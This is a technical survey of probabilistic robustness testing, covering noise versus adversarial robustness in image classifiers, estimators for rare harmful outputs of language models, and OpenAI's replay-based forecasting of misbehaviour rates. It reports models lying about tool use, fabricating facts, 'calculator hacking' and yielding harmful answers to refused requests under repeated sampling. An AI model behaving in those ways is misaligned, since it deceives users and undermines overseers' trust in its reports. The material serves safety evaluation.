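PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues, shows this difference. It compares 229 trained models, covering 7 datasets, 10 architectures and 13 training methods. On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from the start of the report has an average-case robustness of 97.64% under uniform noise of radius 0.03, but 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

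A linear classifier with equal weights shows why both figures can be correct. Uniform noise of radius ε changes the score with a standard deviation of ε/√3, while an attack with the same limit per pixel value can change it by ε√3,072, or 96 of those standard deviations. If an image has a failure probability of 1% under noise, its score is 2.3 standard deviations from the decision boundary, so an attacker needs only 2.4% of the permitted change. At a failure probability of one in a billion, the attacker still needs only 6.2%. Lowering the failure probability within the range that sampling can measure therefore does little to stop this attacker.

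PGD adversarial training trains a network on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves an input in the direction that increases the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way, using ten steps per image and a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. It scored 46.34% under AutoAttack and 99.63% under uniform noise. When trained on uniform noise instead, the network scored 99.12% under uniform noise but 0% under AutoAttack.

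Weaker attacks can miss this kind of failure. The network trained on conditional value-at-risk, described earlier, classified 33.45% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD, but none under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different objective.

Zhang and colleagues drew only 100 noisy copies of each image, which is enough to estimate an average over 10,000 images but too few to estimate p well for any single image. They report that p is at most 1% for 98.01% of the images that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly before noise is added. An image meets that threshold if at most one of its 100 copies fails, so an image whose true p is 3% still has a 19% chance of meeting it.

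### Whether adversarial training improves noise robustness for free

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves noise robustness "for free" and suggest that separate training methods for noise may have limited practical value. But PGD training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images from 94.85% to 83.83%, and their noise scores don't reflect this drop because the scores exclude misclassified images.

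Each product in the table was calculated for this report by multiplying a published noise score by the network's published accuracy on unperturbed images. It is the share of all test images, averaged over the noise, that the network classifies correctly both before and after perturbation. Zhang and colleagues introduce KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training in which the attack tries to move the network's class probabilities as far as possible from those for the unperturbed image.

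| Training of the ResNet-18 | Unperturbed images | Uniform noise, radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

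At radius 0.03, the network with ordinary training scores about nine percentage points higher than the PGD-trained one, but at 0.12 it scores about 35 points lower. A user who expects weak noise would therefore do better with the ordinary network, even though its published noise score is lower.

The products leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise but gets right with it. Counting them could help the PGD-trained network more, because it makes more mistakes without noise. But noise would have to correct more than half of those mistakes to close the gap at radius 0.03, which is unlikely when it changes only 0.37% of the network's correct answers.

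Another published figure supports counting the misclassified images. Zhang and colleagues report that the PGD-trained network's noise robustness at radius 0.03 is 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images. With a test score of 99.63%, the gap could be at most 0.37 points, so the reported gap makes sense only if its calculation included the misclassified images.

Training on Gaussian noise does better than PGD training at the first three radii and about equally well at 0.12. KL-PGD does better than training on Gaussian noise only at 0.12. Training on noise also takes less computation, because it needs one random draw per image instead of a ten-step attack. In the benchmark, an epoch took 3 seconds with uniform noise and 30 seconds with PGD. Under Gaussian test noise, which is stronger at the same radius, PGD training overtakes training on Gaussian noise at a smaller radius.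 The product is 79.2% for PGD training and 77.8% for training on Gaussian noise at radius 0.10, and 76.7% and 65.8% at 0.12.

The radius at which adversarial training becomes worthwhile also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues tested ViT-Large, a pretrained vision transformer with 307 million parameters. Under uniform noise of radius 0.12, the largest radius, the product is 86.7% with ordinary training and 85.6% with PGD training, so ordinary training still scores higher. Training on uniform noise gives 89.1%.

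The benchmark does support the narrower claim that adversarial training gives a network some protection against attacks and makes its remaining correct answers very stable under noise. But it also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and if noise is the only concern, that loss can outweigh the added stability.

### How the choice of noise changes the score

On the same images, the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 has a noise score of 47.07% under uniform noise of radius 0.12, 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. At radius 0.03, the scores are 97.64%, 96.16% and 96.04%, so the failure rate under Gaussian noise is already more than one and a half times the rate under uniform noise.

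Most of this difference probably comes from the strength of the noise. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.58 times its radius. If the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation equal to the radius before it is clipped to that radius, its standard deviation afterwards is 0.72 times the radius. On that assumption, Gaussian noise at radius 0.08 is as strong as uniform noise at 0.10. The scores for these two tests are almost identical, at 61.88% and 61.65%.

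This agrees with Han and colleagues' argument that many small, independent changes have a nearly Gaussian combined effect on a linear score, whatever the distribution of each change. Switching between uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise is therefore a weak test of sensitivity to the input model. All three change each pixel value independently. Blur, shadows and dirt on a lens change neighbouring pixels together, so a high score under independent noise gives little information about their effects.

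### Searching for a harmful distribution

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, address the case where the tester doesn't know the distribution of perturbations. They start from a set of admissible distributions, all confined to the allowed region, and define robustness as the lowest average-case robustness that any of them gives:

minimum over ω in the admissible set of P(the network is correct on x + δ, with δ drawn from ω).

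Strictly, this is an infimum, the greatest value that is no higher than the average-case robustness under any distribution in the set. It can't be lower than worst-case robustness.

The result depends heavily on which distributions are admissible. If they include distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the tester can choose one that always gives an adversarial example, and the measure becomes worst-case robustness. Even a tester who has to use one distribution for all images would do best with a single fixed perturbation, because an average over perturbations can't be worse than the worst of them. The measure differs from an attack only to the extent that the admissible set excludes distributions this concentrated.

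In practice, Wang and colleagues search among mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions. A small neural network sets the weight, mean and spread of each component. The mixture produces a coarse pattern, which the method enlarges smoothly to the size of the image and limits so that no pixel value changes by more than the permitted amount. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture on training images to reduce the correct class's lead in the classifier's output. The final score is a Monte Carlo estimate on test images that the classifier gets right before they are perturbed.

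They compare four versions of the mixture, which may be the same for all images or depend on the image's true class, on features of the image, or on both. The table gives the results for seven-component mixtures, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Perturbation | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
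| Learned, depends on class | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Learned, depends on image features | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| PGD attack | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

At a limit of 8/255, 8.9% of predictions fail under the learned distribution that is the same for all images, about 13 times the rate under uniform noise. A learned distribution can concentrate on smooth patterns that affect many images, while independent noise spreads its strength over thousands of directions. The difference in failure rates is good evidence that a uniform input model can greatly underestimate failures under other noise of the same maximum size.

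The scores are less convincing as conservative estimates. A distribution that can depend on the image can also ignore it, so the true minimum must be at least as low as it is for a single shared distribution, as Wang and colleagues prove. But at 16/255 their search gives 84.17% for distributions that depend on image features and 73.25% for a shared one. Allowing dependence on both class and features should also give a score no higher than class alone, but the search gives 76.27% with both and 64.88% with class alone. In each case, the search missed the minimum by at least 10.9 points. Wang and colleagues still conclude that stronger dependence consistently gives more conservative scores, and they use the version with both for their main comparison between networks.

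Any distribution that the search finds gives an upper limit on the minimum, just as surviving an attack gives an upper limit on worst-case robustness. An assessor who reads the score as the least robustness to expect may be too optimistic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the search to a finite mixture can leave a gap. Their convergence theorem doesn't remove it, because gradient descent may settle at a distribution that small adjustments can't make more harmful, even though a very different one would be far more harmful. When the mixture depended on both class and features, increasing the number of components from 7 to 12 still lowered the score, from 76.27% to 73.11%.

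The score can also depend more on the search than on the classifier under test. The method describes each image with features from an image classifier, which need not be the one under test. All four CIFAR-10 classifiers score between 86.0% and 86.8% with features from a ResNet-50, and between 75.0% and 80.1% with features from a ResNet-18. In the main comparison, each classifier supplies its own features, and the ResNet-50 scores 86.84% against 76.29% for the ResNet-18. When both use ResNet-18 features, the ResNet-50's lead shrinks to about four points. Under uniform noise, the ResNet-18 scores higher, at 97.21% against 94.94%.

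The search would be unnecessary if the tester could put an upper bound on how much more likely any set of perturbations is when the network is in use than under the input model. Such a bound is hard to justify for noise on individual pixels. Reducing the radius of uniform noise on 3,072 pixel values by just 1% makes the remaining perturbations about 3 × 10^13 times as likely as before. A bound is more practical when a few measurable quantities, such as brightness or camera angle, determine the whole perturbation.

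## Estimating rare harmful outputs of language models

A tester can change an image slightly by adding a small number to each pixel value. A language model, however, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so even the smallest edit affects a whole token. Sampling methods that move an input in tiny steps therefore don't apply directly to text.

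The output is usually random as well. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token from them. It repeats this until the answer is complete, so the same question can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Under greedy decoding, the model takes the token with the highest logit, so a given input always produces the same answer.

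Logits also don't show whether a finished answer is harmful, so a judge, often another language model, assigns each answer h = 1 if it is harmful and h = 0 otherwise.

Testers can therefore ask about two different failure probabilities. With greedy decoding, the only randomness is in the input X, drawn from the input model:

p = P(the answer to X is a failure).

For a fixed query c, the randomness is in the answer Y, drawn from the model's possible answers to c:

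p(c) = P(h(Y) = 1).

Suppose model A always fails on 1% of queries and never on the rest, while model B fails 1% of the time on every query. A random query to either model fails with probability 1%. But a user who sends model B the same query 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and testing model B with greedy decoding may reveal no failures.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

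In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study the probability of failure over random inputs. Their models are transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. As a simple stand-in for failure, they use the event that a chosen target token gets the highest logit, which can be checked without a judge. The inputs come from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code or English words, and each token is drawn independently.

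Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to obtain reference probabilities. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and gave each estimation method about 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling usually estimates the probability of a target token as zero.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, with proposals that favour inputs likely to raise the target's logit. The simpler one, ITGIS, keeps the tokens independent and changes the probability of token v at position i from p_i(v) to

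q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v)·exp(s_i(v)/T).

Here s_i(v) is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to that token, which gives a linear estimate of how much the logit would rise if v were at position i. A smaller T shifts the proposal's probability towards high-scoring tokens.

ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. If the target appears only when the last two tokens match, no set of separate probabilities for each position favours all the matching pairs at once. The other method, MHIS, therefore gives each whole input x a probability proportional to p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit. It samples inputs with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time and uses gradients to suggest replacements.

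Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton point out that finding such an input can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that gives a particular code, but we could estimate that code's probability immediately by treating the codes as random.

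The other two methods record the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to them and extrapolate, without searching for an input that produces the rare output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits. It splits them into two uncorrelated parts, a along one direction and the remainder b, then combines every observed a with every observed b. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion synthetic cases. If a and b are independent and contribute equally to the rare output, QLD needs about 1/√p runs to estimate a probability p, instead of 1/p. When p is 10^−8, that is 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

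But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, it stopped improving before it matched importance sampling, and they attribute this to the independence assumption.

The last method, GLD, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It is a simple baseline.

### Scoring estimates that span four orders of magnitude

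An ordinary squared error would ignore almost everything about probabilities this small. Wu and Hilton use a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true p to the estimate p̂:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The paper also reports the mean squared error of the natural logarithm, which ranks the methods in the same order. The table converts those errors into factors, so 5 means a typical estimate is about five times too high or too low. The constant in the top row is the best single guess for all tokens and represents plain sampling.

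| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling does best on average, and MHIS overtakes ITGIS as the models get deeper. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results differ widely between input distributions. On Spanish text with the four-layer model, for example, QLD does better than MHIS. GLD barely improves on the constant, which is a reason for caution about methods such as RoMA that extrapolate from a normal curve on image classifiers.

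All of these errors are smaller than a tester could expect in practice, because Wu and Hilton corrected each method's outputs before scoring them. They fitted the correction, ax^c + b, to the reference probabilities of the other tokens, which a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have. The correction also replaces estimates of zero, for which the loss is undefined, with a small positive number.

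Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth developing, because developers could train a model to lower the estimate itself. With importance sampling, such training amounts to adversarial training on the failing inputs that the sampling finds. Training against an extrapolated estimate might reduce failures that no search has found. The hardest case they discuss is a model that behaves well only when its input looks like part of its training. A tester could choose an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could really receive, but failures might then be far rarer than one in a billion.

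### Splitting on internal values instead of text

Parulekar and Liu use the same models, input distributions and target tokens, but a different estimator and score. Their estimator, GA-AMLS, applies multilevel splitting to the model's final internal values, which are continuous and so make small moves possible again. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit.

Splitting also requires an estimate of how probable each set of internal values is. GA-AMLS rescales the values so that they are uncorrelated, then fits each one separately with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its Markov chain follows the gradient of this fitted distribution, not the gradient of the score. These moves keep the values typical of ordinary inputs, while the rising levels push them towards the event.

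The result is the probability of the event under the fitted distribution, so it can be wrong if the fit is poor in the tails. The sampler may also reach internal values that no text produces. In tuning, normal distributions gave a median loss 5.12 times as high as Student-t distributions, so the assumed shape of the tails matters greatly. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that fitting each value separately still assumes a form of independence. They attribute some severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings to the fitted tails.

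Their scoring rule removes the need for a correction based on known answers. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

p^(α−2) · ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. With α = 1.5, the loss is almost the same whether the estimate is too high or too low by a given factor. A positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

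With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS did better than all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than GA-AMLS. QLD tends to overestimate, and this setting penalizes underestimates more heavily. Safety auditors may therefore prefer QLD, while a team that has to investigate every alarm may prefer GA-AMLS.

The importance-sampling methods did worse than in Wu and Hilton's tests because they often return zero for the rarest tokens, and no correction compensates for those zeros here. The loss for an estimate of zero is finite but can be very large. With α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu chose for it, the loss is about 334 when the true probability is 10^−7, compared with 3.0 for an estimate ten times too low. The average loss of a method that sometimes returns zero therefore depends mainly on how often it does so.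 Parulekar and Liu report that the rankings stay the same when ε varies over four orders of magnitude.

The reference probabilities are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference probability has a relative error of about 48%. This error is small compared with those of the estimators, but it makes comparisons on the rarest tokens less reliable.

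### One answer per query and 10,000 answers per query

Checking only one answer to a fixed query can miss most of the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models trained to refuse them. The requests contained no jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat that training. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

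| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One harmful answer in 10,000 is enough to count a query, provided the judge is right about it, so the rise from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that most of its answers were harmful. Part of the rise may also come from random sampling, because a query can have a substantial chance of a harmful answer even if choosing the most likely token at every step leads to a refusal.

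The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more queries after 1,000 samples each.

### Reweighting answers from a less safe proposal

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal is a less safe variant of the target model, which gives harmful answers more often. As in the earlier formula, the estimate is the average of w_i·h(y_i) over all answers y_i drawn from the proposal q, with the likelihood ratio as the weight:

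w_i = p(y_i | c)/q(y_i | c).

The numerator is the target model's probability of writing the same answer, which is the product of its probabilities for each successive token.

Suppose the target refuses a query with probability 0.999. When it gives a harmful answer, it usually adds a warning. For simplicity, we treat all answers of the same type as a single answer. The table compares two proposals.

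| Answer | Target | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | not needed | 0.5 | not needed |
| Harmful, with a warning | 0.0009 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 90 |
| Harmful, without a warning | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.49999 | 0.0002 |

With the good proposal, about 50 of 100 draws are harmful, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, the correct total. Its relative error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need about 100,000 draws to match that.

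The poor proposal also gives a harmful answer half the time, but almost never one with a warning, which is the kind of harmful answer the target usually gives. In 99% of runs with 1,000 draws, no such answer appears, and the estimate is about 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. The remaining runs usually contain one such answer with a weight of 90, which raises the estimate to about 0.09, ninety times the true value. The estimates still average 0.001 over all runs, as the theory predicts.

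The tester can't detect this problem from a typical run. The run produces about 500 harmful answers with equal weights, and the calculated relative error is only about 3%. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic that measures how evenly the weight is spread over the draws, would also look excellent, because a kind of answer that never appeared doesn't affect it.

Long answers make the importance weights very uneven, even if the proposal covers every kind of harmful answer. Suppose the tokens' log likelihood ratios are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 tokens, the log weight has a standard deviation of 1. If it is normally distributed, the effective number of samples falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per token, the factor is e^9, or about 8,100.

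### Choosing the proposal by cross-entropy

Angell and colleagues can adjust three settings of the proposal:

- how far the less safe variant departs from the target,
- how much of the target's own token probabilities to mix in at each step, and
- after how many tokens to switch to the target for the rest of the answer.

Mixing limits each token's likelihood ratio to at most 1/α, where α is the target's share of the mixture. The limit on the weight of a whole answer grows with its length, to (1/α)^n for n tokens. With α = 0.5, that is 32 after 5 tokens and about 10^30 after 100. Switching to the target early helps because every later token has a ratio of exactly 1.

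Mixing whole answers would give a firmer guarantee. If a tester drew a random 10% of the answers from the target and calculated the weights for the combined distribution, no weight could exceed 10. The method would then need at most about 10 times as many samples as plain sampling, however poor the rest of the proposal was.

Angell and colleagues look for the settings φ that bring the proposal q_φ closest to the ideal one described earlier, which draws only failures. They draw pilot answers with randomly chosen settings and maximize

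Σ w_i·h(y_i)·ln q_φ(y_i | c),

where w_i now corrects for the way the pilot answers were drawn. This cross-entropy criterion favours settings that give a high probability to the harmful answers the target is most likely to write. Angell and colleagues apply it to 10% of the queries and use the resulting proposal for all of them.

The criterion gives a proposal no credit for covering a kind of harmful answer that is absent from the pilot sample. It also penalizes poor coverage only weakly. Halving the probability that the proposal assigns to a harmful answer doubles that answer's contribution to the variance, but changes its term in the criterion's sum only by a constant amount. In the experiments, though, the chosen proposal had a lower error than the alternatives on every model.

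### What the accuracy tests can confirm

Angell and colleagues report that their importance sampling method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For the harmful requests, they compared estimates from 1,000 weighted answers with reference estimates from 10,000 plainly sampled ones. They also used 20 queries each to test two milder failures, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the failures were rare.

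The saving in computation is probably smaller than the saving in samples, because a mixed proposal runs both the target model and the less safe variant to choose each token, and finding good settings takes additional samples.

The references are too noisy to confirm the accuracy of very small estimates. If p(c) is 10^−4, 10,000 answers contain one harmful answer on average, so the relative error of the reference is about 100%. So the claim that 500 samples can estimate probabilities of this size means only that the method is about as good as a very imprecise reference.

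Angell and colleagues also left out queries for which the reference was zero. A query with p(c) = 10^−5 has a 90% chance of giving no harmful answers in 10,000 and being left out. If it is kept, its reference is at least ten times too high. For Olmo-3-7B, about 82% of the queries had no harmful answers in 10,000, so a comparison of this kind covers only about 18% of them. The excluded queries could still have been used to detect overestimates. If all 10,000 answers are harmless, p(c) is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, so a weighted estimate of 0.01 would have been clearly wrong.

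For one query to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10^−12, which is too small to check with any feasible amount of plain sampling. The true probability may be that low, or the proposal may have missed the way Phi-4 usually fails on this query.

Angell and colleagues tested their method only on single questions to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. They also give formulas for reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, but did not test them. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and the weight includes the likelihood ratio of each one.

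### Rarer events and closed models

Angell and colleagues' method needs the target's weights and a proposal that fails in the same ways as the target. Other estimators from 2026 relax one or both of these requirements. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) samples unusual answers with a Markov chain instead of a proposal model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a proposal by gradient descent. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates a probability over inputs for models that outsiders can only prompt.

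| Estimator | Access needed | Main assumption | Rarity and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | The proposal covers the target's harmful answers | About 10^−4, against 10,000 plain samples |
| Dorman and colleagues | Ability to continue a partial answer | A graded score leads gradually to the event | Rarer than 4.2 million plain samples can show, with no independent check there |
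| Yang and colleagues | Weights and gradients | A differentiable signal leads to all the important ways the event can occur | 10^−9, against independent reference probabilities |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and responses | A graded score, and an artificial distribution of prompts | Depends on that distribution, with as few as 200 queries per estimate |

Dorman and colleagues give each answer y a score φ(y) and use a Markov chain to sample from a distribution proportional to p(y)·exp(−λφ(y)), where p(y) is the model's probability of giving that answer. Different values of λ favour high or low scores. Each step of the chain cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The likelihood ratio between the original and the altered distribution is Z·exp(λφ(y)), where Z is a constant that they estimate by combining samples from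 many values of λ. Because p(y) cancels, the method doesn't need token probabilities, only an interface that can continue a partly written answer.

The experiments used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, with answers of 100 tokens. One of the scores was a readability index, which estimates how old a reader must be to follow a text. Each method generated about 400 million tokens, and the Markov chain reached scores far beyond those in the 4.2 million plain samples. Some of these extreme answers were a single syllable repeated dozens of times.

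The two methods can be compared only where plain sampling still finds examples. For outputs too rare for that, Dorman and colleagues rely on confidence intervals from repeated chains and on a check of how much the estimates change when the chains run twice as long. Some estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they claim only that the estimates are likely to have the right order of magnitude. Neither check will reveal a kind of answer that all the chains miss.

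Like splitting, this method needs a graded score, and Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail judge would need a smoother substitute. Yang and colleagues instead define the event with a yes-or-no rule and use a differentiable signal to train the proposal, which is a copy of the target model with altered weights. A penalty keeps the copy close to the target, and the method adjusts the penalty's strength based on the effective sample size.

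Yang and colleagues object that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the event to build and tune a proposal distribution, and that finding these examples can itself be a rare-event problem. This matters less when a less safe variant of the model readily produces examples, but the method would not work for events that no available variant produces.

They tested more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events that depend on whether certain tokens appear in the answer, with probabilities from 10^−7 to 10^−9, they report that their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the training of the proposal. For events rarer than 10^−7 on the smaller model, 95% of repeated 128-sample estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value.

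This is the strongest validation of the four, partly because Yang and colleagues report how large the errors of repeated estimates can be. An average error from a few runs could easily miss the 1% of cases with a huge weight. However, the events had to be simple enough to have reliable reference probabilities, so the results don't show that the method works equally well when a judge has to recognize harm in a long answer. The effective sample size also can't reveal failures that the proposal never produces.

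In the same study, a version of Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10^−5. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method has difficulty reaching isolated failures because it makes local changes to an answer. Splitting can have the same difficulty on images. Yang and colleagues were comparing the method with their own, but their explanation is plausible.

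Eshra and colleagues' method needs neither the target model's weights nor its token probabilities. They draw a point from a low-dimensional Gaussian distribution and convert it into a prompt, using a second language model's numerical representations of tokens. The target model answers with greedy decoding, and the score measures either the length of the answer or how repetitive it is. Because points in the Gaussian space can be moved slightly, the method can use multilevel splitting. They applied it to ten open models and, for excessive length, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

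An estimate from 200 queries can't be precise. If each level keeps a tenth of the samples, estimating a probability of 10^−3 takes three levels of about 70 samples each, and the ideal formula for splitting gives a relative error of about 60%. The choice of surrogate may matter even more, because the prompts come from the geometry of the surrogate's tokens rather than from users, and the estimates vary substantially with the prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as controlled measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

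## Whether the estimates predict behaviour after release

If a language model fails on one query in 10 million, a service that handles a billion queries a day will produce about 100 failures a day. A test on a million queries would have a 90% chance of finding no failures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a similar example of a jailbreak that looks useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million attempts in use.

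Developers therefore need to forecast failure rates before release. They can run a new model on conversations that real users had with the old one and count the failures, or they can extrapolate from the test queries that came closest to causing a failure.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried the first approach at OpenAI. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next response. The input model is therefore a sample of real use.

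The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and identifying details were removed. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't cover them.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or the encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same judge labelled the new model's real responses, and the researchers compared the observed rates with the estimates made before release.

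Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the team knew the outcomes. The team registered them before the model's release in March 2026. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the rates after release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs, each matching a model release with a kind of misbehaviour. Part of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A harder test is whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that every rate is unchanged from the previous model. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses.

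| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Rate after release | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Across all 20 kinds, the median error was a factor of about 1.5, both for the forecasts and for assuming no change. The forecast was closer for 11 of the 20. On the score the team had registered in advance, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change.

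The replay's estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Across all the releases, the replay predicted the direction of changes this large correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only some kinds of harmful content. For those, the replay predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes correctly, and the older tests predicted 7. But developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't tell when to prefer the replay to the previous model's rate.

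Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, but only about 3 times the previous model's rate.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. To check this, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release, where the users' messages are the right ones by construction. The largest forecast error relative to that replay was only about 2.5. They suspect the software that generated the responses, and report that they have since fixed it. This explanation is plausible, but forecasts for a later release are needed to confirm it.

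OpenAI ran the study on its own models, with its own judge and private conversations, and there appears to be no independent replication. Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replay also correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would misbehave more often. Outsiders would still depend on the developer to publish the post-release rates, since nobody else can measure them.

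### The rarest failures that a replay can measure

The GPT-5.2 data contain about 200,000 conversations. If the GPT-5.4 forecasts used all of them, the forecast of 1.3 extremist responses per 100,000 is based on two or three responses, and its relative error is about 60%. A failure with a probability of 10^−7 would have a 98% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. The rarest of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour was 220 times as common as such a failure, occurring in 2.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses.

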